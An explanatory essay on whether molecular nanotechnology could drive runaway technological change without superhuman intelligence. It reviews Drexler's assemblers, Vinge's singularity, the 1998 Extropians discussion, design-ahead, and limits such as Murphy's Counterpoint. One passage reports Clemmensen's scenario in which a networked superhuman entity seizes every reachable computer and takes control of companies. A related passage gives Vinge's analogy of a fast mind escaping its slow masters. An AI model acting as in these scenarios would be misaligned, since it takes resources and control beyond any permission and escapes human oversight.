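# Could molecular nanotechnology cause runaway technological change without superhuman intelligence?

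## What the question asks

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed way of making things in which machines place molecules exactly where a design specifies and can build more such machines. The American engineer Eric Drexler developed the idea in the 1980s. In the same decade Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, began giving talks about a coming "singularity", a break in history that would follow the creation of minds greater than human ones. Readers of both men soon asked how the two ideas were related. Machines that can build almost anything, including copies of themselves, might be enough to cause runaway technological progress. Or they might go unused for lack of designs until something more intelligent than people took over the design work.

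### Machines that place molecules

Most manufacturing handles matter in bulk. A steelworks melts ore by the tonne. A chemist mixes reagents whose molecules collide at random, and chooses the temperature and solvent so that most collisions give the right product. Drexler instead proposed mechanosynthesis, in which a machine moves a reactive molecule to a chosen spot on the workpiece and presses until a bond forms. The Foresight Institute, which promotes the field, defines molecular nanotechnology as "thorough, inexpensive control of the structure of matter". It illustrates this with an automated factory, including its conveyor belts and robot arms, shrunk a million times and running a million times faster on workpieces the size of molecules.

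These proposals centre on the assembler, a molecular machine that builds other structures by guiding chemical reactions under program control. A general assembler, which might really be a set of specialised ones, could make nearly any stable structure. *What is Transhumanism?*, an essay on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's website, adds the condition that somebody has to give the assembler a detailed specification. Dan Clemmensen (1996), in *Paths to the Singularity*, likewise wrote that assemblers could build essentially anything that can be designed. An assembler would remove most of the work of making a thing, but somebody would still have to design it. Much of the later disagreement is about this requirement.

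Living cells show that a limited version of molecular nanotechnology is possible. A cell uses molecular machinery to copy itself and make a broad range of proteins. But no cell makes a diamond gear, and *What is Transhumanism?* points out that evolution has reached only part of what chemistry allows, mostly soft structures based on carbon.

Self-replication means that a machine or factory makes a working copy of itself from supplied materials and energy. It matters here because molecular nanotechnology would need more devices than anyone could build one at a time. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, lists the capabilities that Drexler proposed in his book *Nanosystems*. Each device would perform more than a million operations a second, and a system of them would assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (just under three hours). A kilogram of carbon contains about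 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. If each operation adds one atom, a device working at a million operations a second adds 10¹⁰ atoms in that time, so the job needs about 5 × 10¹⁵ devices. Starting from a single device that copies itself, and whose copies do the same, 53 doublings are enough to produce them.

How long 53 doublings take depends on the doubling time, and writers differ enormously on it. *Molecular Manufacturing*, an essay urging governments and others to start planning for the technology, puts the doubling time of manufacturing capacity at a matter of hours. At three hours each, the 53 doublings take about a week. In *Social Implications of Nanotech*, the economist Robin Hanson counted a local manufacturing plant as self-reproducing if it could copy itself within a year. If each copy took the full year, the 53 doublings would take 53 years.

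The machine that copies itself could be a free-roaming robot, but it could also be a factory fixed to a bench and fed with purified chemicals, which builds a second factory when someone orders one. It also doesn't have to make everything. In Hanson's scenarios, as published in *Societal Implications of Nanoscience and Nanotechnology II*, a "general" plant might make most consumer goods, most household furniture, or just most kinds of mattresses.

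The nanotechnology sold in shops today differs from molecular nanotechnology. Sunscreens contain zinc oxide particles a few tens of nanometres across, and some makers of sports equipment mix carbon nanotubes into their plastics. Factories make these materials by bulk processes, in which no machine places individual atoms, and a nanotube cannot make another nanotube. *Molecular Manufacturing* uses the term "structural nanotechnology" for the work most projects were doing when the essay appeared. Clemmensen also thought that using "nanotechnology" to mean making very small structures was too broad to be useful here, and reserved the word for building machinery with atomic precision.

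Nobody has built a general assembler. *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a review by the charity evaluator GiveWell that uses a newer name for molecular nanotechnology, found little consensus on whether the technology is feasible or on when, if ever, anyone might develop it. The debate about runaway change is therefore about what would happen if the machines worked.

### What Vinge meant by the singularity

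Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, predicted that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Animals adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection can test things in the world. People can test things in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that a mind that ran such simulations much faster would speed up progress again, and could work on creating a still more intelligent mind in even less time.

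He listed four routes to such minds: computers, large networks together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human intellect. Assemblers are not on the list, but the first three routes depend on better computer hardware, which assemblers could presumably supply.

The mathematician John von Neumann had used the word "singularity" earlier, apparently to refer to ordinary technical progress. Vinge noted the difference and wrote that for him "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". By Vinge's definition, nanotechnology without superhuman minds cannot produce a singularity, but the definition does not settle whether assemblers could cause runaway technological change without such minds.

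In *Singularity and Predictability*, Bostrom (1998) distinguished three things that writers had meant by "the singularity", separating the speed of technological change from superhuman intelligence. Verticality is a point in time at which technological development becomes extremely fast. Superintelligence is the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence. Unpredictability is the claim that beyond some point people can predict nothing, except perhaps what they can deduce directly from physics. Bostrom thought that Vinge believed all three but had not made clear whether all three were part of the definition. If progress went vertical and superintelligence arrived, but people could still foresee a good deal, one could say either that there was no singularity or that there was one and Vinge had been wrong about its nature. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but one worth settling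 so that people would not talk past each other.

In his reply, Vinge described Verticality as just a plausible side effect of creating superintelligence. Nanotechnology is interesting because it might cause Verticality without superintelligence. Unpredictability has little bearing on this question.

### Four things assemblers might bring

Verticality is a loose idea, since an "extremely great" speed fits several different histories. Consider a hypothetical economy that doubles in size every twenty years until assemblers arrive in year 0. In one history, wealth jumps once: the assemblers raise output tenfold almost immediately, and the economy then goes back to doubling every twenty years. In another, there is no jump, but the growth rate rises lastingly because the doubling time falls to five years and stays there.

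Runaway change means that progress speeds itself up, so each advance shortens the wait for the next. Suppose an economy doubles in twenty years, then again in ten, then in five, and so on. These times add up to forty years. If the economy starts at size 1, the smooth curve 40/(40 − *t*), where *t* is the number of years elapsed, has the same doublings and grows without limit as *t* approaches 40.

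For a long time, the runaway economy has grown the least of the three. At year 20 the economy that jumped is 20 times its original size, the one with steady fast growth is 16 times its original size, and the runaway has doubled. The runaway overtakes steady fast growth only about two months before year 40. Growth in the first decade of nanotechnology, whether fast or slow, would therefore be poor evidence of whether change was runaway. To tell, one would have to look at whether the doubling times were shrinking.

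In *Models of Technological Singularity*, a survey of growth models, Anders Sandberg (2013) traced the difference between exponential and faster growth to the kind of feedback involved. If growth is proportional to the existing stock, it is exponential, with a constant doubling time. If efficiencies of scale mean that doubling the stock more than doubles growth, the curve can become steeper than any exponential and even reach infinity at a finite date. Sandberg read the infinity as a likely sign that growth will shift to another pattern or that factors outside the model will start to matter, not as a literal prediction. Vinge also denied that his singularity meant anything would become infinite.

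Runaway technological change is also different from machines multiplying out of control. A self-copying device that escaped its makers could do great damage without any advance in technology, because every copy would follow the same design.

### Three readings of "without superhuman intelligence"

Read strictly, "without superhuman intelligence" means that human engineers alone, in ordinary numbers and at ordinary speed, design everything the assemblers build. But engineers already had help from software when the debate began. Vinge remarked in 1993 that computer-aided design and symbolic mathematics programs had released people from most low-level drudgery.

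A looser reading allows automated engineering, in which software does engineering design with little human help but is weaker than people in general ability. Such a program might lay out a machine with a million parts and be unable to follow a conversation. The border between automated engineering and superhuman intelligence is blurry, because people and software can be much more capable together than apart. Vinge thought that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He also thought that such partnerships, taken far enough, were an easier way to reach superhumanity than artificial intelligence alone.

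The loosest reading allows minds of human quality that run much faster than a human brain. The usual example is an upload, a computer emulation of a particular person's brain. In a draft FAQ answer, Bostrom (1998) described the basic idea as scanning the brain's synaptic structure and then having a computer perform the same computations the brain normally would. A faster computer would make the upload think faster but would not otherwise improve its mind.

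Vinge called fast thinking of this kind "weak superhumanity", and his essay gives conflicting examples of how much it would achieve. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of living as a dog. He also imagined a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, and had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way to escape. The second case seems closer to engineering, since people can already design machines and the fast minds would be doing more of that work.

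The answer can depend on whether uploads count as superhuman, which is partly a choice of words. Bostrom called them weak superintelligences. Suppose that assemblers lead to uploads, and the uploads then transform the world in a year. By Bostrom's definition, superhuman intelligence caused the change. If "superhuman" is reserved for minds of better quality, the same events show nanotechnology causing the change without superhuman intelligence.

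### The discussion of September 1998

Hanson thought that conversations about the singularity ranged too widely to examine any part of it properly. He explained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he therefore invited 34 people to comment specifically on Vinge's version, including the physicist Freeman Dyson, the artificial-intelligence pioneer Marvin Minsky and the economist Hal Varian. Thirteen people sent comments, including Bostrom and Sandberg, and Vinge replied to each one. From 6 to 20 September, anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical future technology.

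In the same comment that separated the three claims, Bostrom named superintelligence and nanotechnology as the two most important future technologies. By nanotechnology he meant mature molecular manufacturing with a nearly general assembler. He did not know which would arrive first, but he expected either one to lead to the other fairly soon. If nanotechnology existed without superintelligence, he expected very fast progress but no singularity. Vinge agreed that there would be no singularity in that case.

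Drexler, the best-known advocate of assemblers, was on Hanson's invitation list but was not among the thirteen who commented, so his side of the argument has to come from his books.

Four answers stand out in this discussion and the writing around it. Drexler and writers close to him expected assemblers to replace most existing technology quickly, with people and automated engineering doing the design. Bostrom and Vinge thought that progress without superintelligence would speed up until the difficulty of design limited it, and Vinge expected it to level off. Bostrom (1998), in *Singularity*, a post to the email list, also argued that superhuman intelligence would soon follow, because a general assembler would let people build uploads and run them at enormous speed. Hanson, an economist, considered the radical scenarios less likely than the conventional ones and looked for the separate assumptions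 needed to get from cheap, precise manufacturing to a sudden transformation.

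## The case that assemblers alone would transform technology quickly

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler predicted an "assembler breakthrough" after which engineers could make whatever they could design, without the usual difficulties with materials and fabrication. He expected it to affect almost all technology. He argued, roughly, that the first assembler would build others, which would build more, until there were tons of them. Manufacturing would then be cheap, and anybody with a finished design could have the product almost at once. Most doubts about the argument concern the supply of finished designs. Drexler and his allies answered that people could do much of the designing in advance, and that quick, cheap trials would speed up design itself.

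### From one assembler to cheap production

The first assembler would probably work poorly. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, quotes a proposal for a crude first device to show that the technology works and then build a better one. According to the proposal, a manufacturing system can improve rapidly only if its own products can improve it. A semiconductor plant makes chips, but nobody can build the next plant out of chips alone, so each generation of production line costs more than the last. Assemblers would build their successors by the same methods they use for everything else.

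People disagree about how long the crude stage would last. In a September 1996 email exchange, Clemmensen asked what could hold the technology back once each version helped make a better one. He could think only of the economic disruption it would cause. Peter McCluskey replied that it was silly to expect the first assemblers to be general-purpose devices that people could easily program.

Writers on Drexler's side sometimes allowed for a slow start too. *Unbounding the Future*, a 1991 popular book by Drexler, Chris Peterson and Gayle Pergamit, includes a fictional scenario in the chapter *Policy and Prospects* in which Japanese researchers build an assembler, a French laboratory soon builds another on different principles, and public life goes on much as before. In their argument, rapid change begins later, with an assembler general enough to copy itself and make most other things.

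Drexler estimated how quickly such a machine could copy itself from the number of atoms it would contain. It would need several arms, chemical-processing equipment, a small computer, and a tape of instructions and a device to read it. He put the total at fewer than 150 million atoms, but assumed a billion to leave a wide margin. At a million atoms a second, the machine would finish a copy in 1,000 seconds, about the time a bacterium takes under good conditions. If every copy kept copying itself, there would be more than 68 billion of them after ten hours.

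Assemblers in that number are useful because their owners can reprogram them. If a ton of assemblers can build another ton of assemblers in 1,000 seconds, it can build a ton of something else about as fast. Large solid objects would take longer. Drexler imagined a flat sheet covered with assembler arms, each adding a million atoms a second, and calculated that they would take about an hour to build a layer as thick as paper. A slab one metre thick would take more than a year, and much faster arms might overheat. He suggested that small assemblers could make blocks for bigger machines to stack, or could put up a scaffold and then work throughout its volume, as builders work on all the floors of a skyscraper once the frame is up.

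His main example is a rocket engine grown in a vat. An operator lowers in a base plate carrying a "seed", a tiny computer that holds the plans, and pumps in a milky fluid full of assemblers. Over a few hours, the assemblers link up into a scaffold in the shape of the engine. The pumps then replace the loose assemblers with a fluid carrying fuel and raw materials, and the scaffold builds the engine out of diamond fibres, aluminium oxide and other materials. The process takes less than a day and needs almost no human attention. The finished engine has over 90 percent less mass than a metal one.

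Drexler called this engine "fundamentally quite conventional", which helps his case for speed. If early products could be familiar machines made of much better materials, nobody would have to wait for a new theory of rocketry. But designing the engine takes more than substituting diamond for steel in an old blueprint. A person or a program has to match its internal lattice to the expected stress at each point and lay out the cooling tubes that fill its walls.

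MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* uses the potato to explain why the products would be cheap. A potato contains tens of thousands of genes and proteins and intricate molecular machinery, yet it sells for less than a dollar a pound, mainly because it can make more potatoes with some soil, water, air and sunlight. A programmable machine that could copy itself should lower the cost of manufactured goods in the same way. The comparison is fair for production, although potatoes still cost something because farmers need land and have to get the crop to market. It is less helpful for design, since nobody had to pay an engineer to invent the potato.

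In another of the 1996 emails, Clemmensen predicted that making almost anything locally would cost less than transporting it from a central site. Assemblers could build tools, use those to build other tools, and eventually make nearly any product from raw matter and energy. A single custom-made article would then be much cheaper than it is now, and mass production would lose most of its advantage. When Hanson pressed him, Clemmensen called this a gut feeling and said that without a working example they both had only opinions. Hanson replied that he wanted people who speculated about such things to admit the uncertainties at the start.

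*Unbounding the Future* describes what a manufacturer might look like at the end of this process. In a scenario from the chapter *Working with Nanotechnology*, the Red Cross needs emergency equipment after an earthquake and orders it from a firm called Desert Rose. The manager postpones orders for video wallpaper and diamond baseballs to free three of the firm's assembler pools. The Red Cross sends the design as software, which arrives within minutes and runs on an ordinary desktop computer. Desert Rose has its own library of designs but usually buys or rents designs, or uses files from its customers. It needs no new machinery to make a product for the first time.

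In his later book *Radical Abundance* (2013), Drexler takes digital media as his model and expects change to come at a similar speed. Once people have music players, a new song can reach millions in a day, because nobody has to build a factory for it. Physical products could spread that way if homes or neighbourhoods had general-purpose factories. A town could download the file for a new kind of water pump and have the pump that afternoon. But people would still have to design the pump, just as musicians still have to write the song.

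### Only one path is needed

In *Paths to the Singularity*, Clemmensen placed the assembler in a wider theory of progress. He thought that progress had been speeding itself up since at least the Renaissance by increasing the number of people who could contribute, reducing the time each spent on necessities, and giving them better tools for making still better ones. Occasionally an invention such as the printing press or the computer crossed a threshold and raised the rate of progress. He used "singularity" to mean a threshold that would allow the equivalent of many more thresholds in rapid succession. Soon afterwards, he thought, anything the laws of physics permitted would be achievable.

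Clemmensen wrote that any one of molecular nanotechnology, genetic engineering, neural implants and artificial intelligence could bring this about. But he didn't see how people could improve human brains quickly by genetic engineering, and he thought neural implants relied on an unproven assumption, that the brain has untapped potential that a better connection would release.

John Clark made the point more briefly in the September 1998 email discussion. Hanson had suggested that progress in artificial intelligence depended on many small insights, each needing years of reading and experience. Clark asked what would happen if the rate of discovering such insights rose astronomically. He added that "you only need one path to go somewhere", and that artificial intelligence was only one path to the singularity, nanotechnology was another, and quantum computers were perhaps a third.

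That is true if the paths are separate. If artificial intelligence and nanotechnology each have an independent 50 percent chance of causing runaway change, the chance that at least one of them does is 75 percent. But suppose nanotechnology can cause runaway change only by supplying the computers for artificial intelligence. Then if nobody can write the software for artificial intelligence, both paths fail, so Clark's list should count them as one.

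Hanson answered that he would first need to hear why anyone expected an astronomical increase in the rate of insights. A few days later he said that Drexler had privately expressed dramatic opinions about how soon nanotechnology would come and how fast things would then change, but had not defended them in public, as far as Hanson knew. *Engines of Creation* does give reasons for expecting a sudden leap, although it sets no date. One reason is that engineers would start work before the assemblers arrived.

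### Designing before the machines exist

Drexler called this design-ahead. He reasoned that at some point assemblers would be close, a serious and well-funded programme would be developing them, and people would know roughly what they could do. By then, molecular engineers would have good design software, because they would have needed it to get that far. Competing companies and countries would hardly wait for the first assembler before deciding what to build with it. Years of quiet design work might then "erupt into hardware with unprecedented suddenness".

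Designers often do get ahead of manufacturers. A chapter of *Unbounding the Future* gives as examples Leonardo da Vinci's chain drives and ball bearings and Charles Babbage's mechanical computer. These were workable in theory, but nobody at the time could machine the parts accurately enough. Drexler's engineers would have the advantage of testing their designs in computer simulations of molecules. They could leave generous margins where the simulation might be wrong and prepare alternatives in case a design still failed. Drexler thought many systems designed this way would work when first built.

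Ted Kaehler, a computer scientist, imagined people sending thousands of stored designs to the first assemblers. If each design needed its own factory, the designs would reach the market slowly, as they do now. General assemblers could start on all of them in the same week, and having more assemblers would shorten the wait for each product.

Chris Phoenix, research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, did a large piece of design-ahead in his paper *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*. It starts from a fabricator, a small device that can do mechanosynthesis, and works out how to combine many of them into a factory. It covers power, control of the chemistry, radiation damage, the joints between parts and product design. Phoenix concluded that the factory should be able to duplicate itself, and that people could already do preliminary designs for it and many of its products.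 He also thought a nanofactory might follow quite soon after the first fabricator. Treder, in *Nanofactory Design Study Prompts Concern*, a statement from the same centre, described a factory small enough for personal use that could rapidly make a wide range of advanced products, including more nanofactories. All of this assumes a working fabricator, so the paper is better evidence about the step from fabricator to factory than about whether either will ever exist.

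Phoenix also explained how design-ahead could take the public by surprise. GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014) records his concern that a secret government programme, on the model of the Manhattan Project, could develop several component technologies at once and have designs ready for when they worked. He thought this might take as little as ten years, perhaps with no outward warning. The programme wouldn't need the most famous physicists and chemists, so nobody would notice them going quiet. He expected a public effort by hobbyists and academics to advance piecemeal, leaving society time to adjust. He thought that effort had a reasonable chance of achieving some atomically precise building within five years, but wouldn't produce a nanofactory soon.

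It is hard to keep assemblers secret and also have a large store of designs ready for them. If the whole world expects assemblers, thousands of companies can design products in advance, but few people will be surprised when the machines appear. A secret programme could surprise everyone, but only its own staff would have been working on designs, so it might have many weapons ready and little else.

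A more general limit of design-ahead is that it moves work to an earlier date without reducing the amount of work. Suppose an industry completes 100 designs a year and stores them for ten years while it waits for assemblers. When the machines arrive, 1,000 new products might appear in a month. To consumers this would look like an explosion, but in the terms of the earlier growth examples it would be a jump, because the store would then be empty and the industry would go back to 100 designs a year unless something else had made its designers faster.

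The store would also have gaps. Drexler wrote that modern minds can foresee only a few of the technologies to come, just as Leonardo foresaw only a few of the possible mechanical devices. People think of many good uses for a new machine after they have had it for a while.

Billy Brown, writing on the same email list in 1999, thought that extreme design-ahead would need automated engineering, meaning an artificial intelligence that could turn a description of what a widget should do into a design. Chip designers already had software that did something like this, but it had taken decades to develop. Brown thought design-ahead would also need computers that could quickly simulate the motions of millions of atoms, which was well beyond the machines of the time. Drexler's single assembler has about a million atoms and his complete replicator up to a billion, so if Brown was right, even the basic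 equipment would have been hard to test in simulation.

### Making design faster by making trials cheap

Rapid prototyping, the other answer to the worry about design, would still help after the stored designs ran out. Engineers seldom get a product right the first time, so they build a prototype, test it, and change the design. In the GiveWell conversation, Phoenix said that general-purpose nanofactories would speed up this cycle because they could build parts on the spot. Foresight Institute's *Molecular Manufacturing Step by Step*, a release about another of his papers, suggests that rapid prototyping of nanoscale devices could be a boon to medical research.

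Assemblers could save engineers a lot of time. Suppose a pump takes ten prototypes to get right, and each one takes two weeks of thinking and eight weeks of waiting for parts. The project lasts 100 weeks. If assemblers made the parts the same day, it would last about 20 weeks, and the same team could design five pumps in the time it used to spend on one. The team might do even better, since people who can test an idea the same day will probably try more ideas and argue less about each.

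Better tools have shortened research in this way before. *Unbounding the Future* quotes Mark Pearson, the director of molecular biology at Du Pont, on working out the structure of a protein. When he was a graduate student in the 1950s, the saying was "one protein, one career". By the time of the interview, the work took about a year, or a few months in the best cases, partly because biologists could now get enough of the protein to study. The same book describes an advanced chip project at the American company TRW in the early 1980s that depended on a German firm cooling its glass lenses slowly enough to make them accurate, which the firm couldn't do. With a general assembler in the building, engineers would have fewer suppliers to wait for.

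These examples are encouraging because they show that a lack of tools holds back some research, but we can't tell from them how much of engineering is held back in the same way. The improvement in protein work also took more than thirty years, and finding the structure of an existing protein is a different job from designing a new machine.

Drexler also thought testing would go faster because engineers would need fewer trials. Much testing is necessary because ordinary materials are hard to predict. Nobody can say exactly how a new alloy will behave after being forged and then bent ten million times, since tiny cracks weaken it and the cracks depend on the details of processing. A part with nearly every atom in its intended place should be easier to predict. Designers would then experiment only when it was faster or cheaper than calculating, or when they lacked basic knowledge. In medicine,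 though, basic knowledge is often lacking, and a patient's body will take just as long to react to a new device no matter how quickly a factory made it.

The pump example also shows what limits the gains. Once the parts arrive within a day, a factory a thousand times faster would save almost no time, because the project now consists of twenty weeks of thinking. Assemblers could shorten the project further only by helping with that thinking.

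### Where the argument needs thinking machines

Drexler's fastest scenarios also rely on software to do some of the engineering. *Engines of Creation* distinguishes technical artificial intelligence, which deals with the physical world, from social artificial intelligence, which deals with human minds. Drexler expected technical artificial intelligence to have the greater effect on the technology race because it leads to automated engineering. It might also be easier to develop than a machine that could pass for human in conversation. At the time, designers could already give a program a description of what a chip should do and get back a detailed layout. Drexler expected such software to take over more and more of the work until engineers only proposed goals and chose among the solutions. This would bring assemblers sooner and "increase the leap that follows".

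Assemblers would in turn build better hardware for automated engineering. Drexler described a block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug, with circuits modelled on the brain but running a million times faster. It would draw fifteen megawatts, and a pipe as wide as the mug would carry away three tons of boiling-hot water every minute. Every ten seconds it would do a year of one human engineer's full-time design work, or about 360 engineer-years an hour. Such systems would still have to wait for some experiments, but assemblers could build the apparatus in minutes and run a million experiments at once.

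Drexler predicts the "great upward leap" in the rate of technological advance only after assemblers have built computers that design things at enormous speed. He expects even this runaway change to end, with many fields quickly reaching the limits set by natural law and stopping on a "lofty plateau".

Whether this counts as change without superhuman intelligence depends on how one classifies the sapphire block. It might be hopeless at conversation and no more inventive than a good human engineer, in which case it is automated engineering and Drexler's claim holds under the looser reading of the question. But it could also count as a weak superintelligence, since it is modelled so closely on a brain and runs a million times faster. Drexler didn't think the label was important. He wrote of software that could produce bold new designs without human help: "Will most people call such systems intelligent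 ..." He may well be right when it comes to predicting what would happen to the world, but the label matters a great deal in deciding whether nanotechnology or intelligence would be the cause.

He was also less sure about artificial intelligence than about assemblers. Decades before Sputnik, thoughtful engineers were confident that rockets could reach the Moon, and he thought their successors could be as confident of building assemblers. Genuine artificial intelligence, he thought, would need new science, which put it "beyond firm projection". He believed automated engineering largely avoided this problem because simple versions already worked and people only had to extend them. But they would have to extend them from laying out chips to inventing most of future technology, which is a large step.

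Clemmensen's argument relied even more openly on computers. He believed that if the assembler set off the singularity, it would do so first through a massive increase in computing power. He thought it more likely that people and software would set it off by combining over the internet into an entity slightly more intelligent than the cleverest human, where "intelligence" meant technical creativity. Within hours, this entity would rewrite its own software to make the best use of every computer it could reach. It would then gain control of suitable companies, order new machine tools, and only after that build assemblers. In this scenario a superhuman intelligence invents molecular nanotechnology, the reverse of the order that the case for assemblers alone requires.

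In a May 1998 message that Clemmensen answered, Greg Burch argued that full assembler-based manufacturing would require so much information to run that computers would first have to improve by many orders of magnitude, and in kind as well as in capacity. He therefore expected such manufacturing some time after 2015. If Burch was right, very powerful computers would have to come before mature assemblers, and it would be hard to say afterwards which had caused the transformation.

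### What human engineers could do with assemblers

We can isolate what assemblers contribute by assuming that they work as advertised, but that automated engineering never gets much beyond the software of the 1980s and computers stay about as powerful as they were then. This assumption is artificial, because computers are among the first products anyone would want from an assembler, and Drexler thought that leaving artificial intelligence out of one's expectations amounted to living in a fantasy. But better hardware doesn't come with design software. Clemmensen's favoured path depended on a link between people and computers, and he called software "the hard part" of that link.

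Much of the case survives. Factories could multiply quickly wherever they had materials, energy and permission, and could make existing kinds of goods cheaply and from much better materials. The first years would also bring whatever products people had designed in advance. Together, these changes could transform everyday life, industry and war faster than any earlier technology has, without anyone cleverer than a good engineer of today. The arms race that Phoenix worries about, for instance, would require only that one country have weapons designs and a lead in manufacturing the weapons.

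After that, progress would depend on how fast people could think of new things to make and get them to work. Rapid prototyping would speed this up, perhaps several times over in fields where engineers now spend most of their time waiting for parts. But runaway change would require each improvement to make the next one come sooner. Once assemblers could produce prototypes the same day, faster assemblers couldn't shorten the wait much further.

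Clemmensen's account of progress suggests another feedback. If machines did nearly all the manufacturing, many more people could spend their lives designing, and cheap workshops would let them test their ideas at home. A world with twenty times as many inventors would presumably invent faster. But the supply of people would eventually run out, and assemblers can't make more engineers, who take years to train.

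## The case that progress would speed up and then level off

In his 1998 comment on Vinge's essay, Bostrom granted that assemblers could do nearly everything their advocates hoped, but he still expected fast progress without a singularity unless superhuman intelligence also arrived. He reasoned that people would face huge problems designing complex machines and medical instruments. He thought nanotechnology would presumably need several years to take over most manufacturing.

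Several years is fast for such a large change, since factories took decades to replace steam engines with electric motors. Bostrom rejected only the idea that an assembler could transform the world in days or weeks if humans alone decided what it should build.

Medical instruments illustrate his point better than Drexler's rocket engine would have, because the engine's designers could draw on a century of rocketry. Designers of a device that repairs cells would have no earlier version to build on, and would first have to learn a great deal about what goes wrong in cells.

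Vinge agreed with Bostrom and went further, writing that tools and design problems would become so complex that "progress as a whole would level off". Even if design limits progress, it could still continue indefinitely at a high speed. It would level off only if the difficulty of design grew faster than people's skill at it.

### Stent's golden age

Vinge called the levelled-off world "Gunther Stent's golden age". Stent, a molecular biologist at Berkeley, published *The Coming of the Golden Age: A View of the End of Progress* in 1969. His reasons for expecting progress to end differed from Vinge's. According to reviews of the book by Dickerson and Delbruck, two Caltech professors, Stent thought that insecurity drives people to master the world around them. In his view, progress makes life secure, and children who grow up in security acquire less of this drive, so progress removes its own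 cause. In the end, a few remaining strivers keep the economy going while everyone else enjoys a life of leisure, which Stent compared to life in Polynesia.

Stent also thought the sciences were approaching their limits. In his view, chemistry and biology had few deep problems left, or soon would. Physics had no natural end, but its experiments were becoming too expensive and its aims less clear. Mathematics had no end either, though the human brain might not be able to solve its future problems. Only this last worry is much like Vinge's, which was that engineers could be as ambitious as ever and still fail because their projects had become too complicated.

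Dickerson replied to Stent with the example of farming, which people in the Middle East took up around 9000 BC. Farming brought affluence, but most people did not become idle. Because one family could now feed many, others could become full-time artisans, and cities and writing eventually followed. But Dickerson also pointed out that farming itself changed little for the next ten thousand years. A Neolithic observer who measured progress by the number of newly domesticated species would have seen it stop soon after it started.

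This history gives some support to both sides of the argument about assemblers. A burst of invention can end in a very long plateau, as it did in farming. But farming had also freed people for other work, and the later advances came from them. Assemblers might likewise bring materials close to their physical limits within a few years and free much of the population to work on other problems.

Vinge had cited Stent's book before, in the original version of his essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), when he wrote that without superhuman minds "we would get a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He also noted that, according to Stent, transhuman intelligence would be enough to upset the forecast.

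Vinge did not explain in 1993 what would stop people from absorbing the riches, but his later talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007) suggests an answer. He cited "Edelson's Law", that the number of important insights nobody is having grows exponentially with time, and attributed this to progress too rapid for human minds to keep up with. Suppose assemblers gave engineers 1,000 new materials. They could be paired in about 500,000 ways, and a profession that could study 1,000 pairs a year would need 500 years to study them all. With 10,000 materials it would need about 50,000 years. Most of the useful combinations would go unused, even though anyone could make them in an afternoon.

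### Murphy's Counterpoint

Vinge's most definite account of what could stop progress concerns software. In his 1998 replies he imagined an essayist in 2050 who has to explain why the singularity obviously could never have happened. The barrier that seemed likeliest to Vinge was something he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Murphy's Counterpoint is that the greatest possible effectiveness of a software system rises only in proportion to the logarithm of the power of its hardware. In symbols,

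*E* = *k* log₁₀ *H*

where *H* is hardware power, *E* is the best effectiveness that software can reach on it, and *k* is a constant.

Suppose hardware power goes from 10⁶ to 10¹² units. Its logarithm goes from 6 to 12, so a millionfold improvement in hardware only doubles the effectiveness of the software. Doubling it again would require 10²⁴ units, a further trillionfold improvement.

Suppose assemblers build the computers and double the world's hardware every day. Hardware then grows from 10⁶ units to 10¹² in about 20 days, and software becomes twice as effective. The next doubling of effectiveness takes 40 days, and the one after that takes 80. Runaway change would require each doubling of effectiveness to take less time than the last, but each takes twice as long, even though hardware grows exponentially.

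A rule about software matters for nanotechnology because an assembler follows a program. In December 1998, Brown wrote on the Extropians list that nanotechnology would make physical construction more like software design. He expected the designs to become too complex for even the computers of 2020, and for human engineers, long before the technology was mature. If he was right, engineers would no longer have to worry about castings and suppliers, but they would have the same trouble with complexity that programmers have.

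Vinge offered Murphy's Counterpoint as a conjecture and said he was not claiming it was true. He called his own wording "a bungle" because it gave no way to measure the effectiveness of software. The predicted gain in effectiveness also depends on the units used to measure hardware. If computing power rises from 10⁶ to 10¹², its logarithm goes from 6 to 12, so effectiveness doubles. In units a thousand times smaller, the same increase is from 10⁹ to 10¹⁵, so the logarithm goes from 9 to 15 and effectiveness rises by only two-thirds. The claim that every tenfold increase in hardware adds the same amount of effectiveness does not depend on the units.

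Some measurements fit that claim. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, studied chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, and found that exponential increases in computing power were associated with linear improvements in performance. Ten times the computing power came with a gain of 242 points in chess and 246 in Go on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. In weather prediction, it came with three-day forecasts that were a third of a degree more accurate.

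These results are less gloomy than they sound, because they depend on how one measures performance. The Elo scale is logarithmic. A player with a 242-point advantage should score about four points for every one the opponent scores, so we can say either that ten times the computing power adds 242 points or that it multiplies the odds by about four. There is no agreed scale for the quality of an engineering design, so it is hard to know which description would suit engineering better.

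Chess also shows how much better software can get on old hardware. Thompson and colleagues found that computing power explained 88 percent of the variation in the performance of chess programs. But they also cite a study which found that a modern program running on an ordinary computer from 1994 would have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion whom IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat a few years later. This is consistent with Murphy's Counterpoint, which limits only how good the best software for a given machine could be. Software can improve a great deal before it reaches that limit, and nobody knows how far below it today's design software is.

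Vinge suggested a way to tell which future was coming. If people went on building large systems by conventional software engineering, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. A singularity was more likely if they turned to less predictable methods modelled on biology, and it became natural to describe the most powerful systems as one would describe animals. The most capable AI systems today are neural networks, which people train on examples instead of programming line by line. By Vinge's test, Murphy's Counterpoint looks less likely than it did in 1998.

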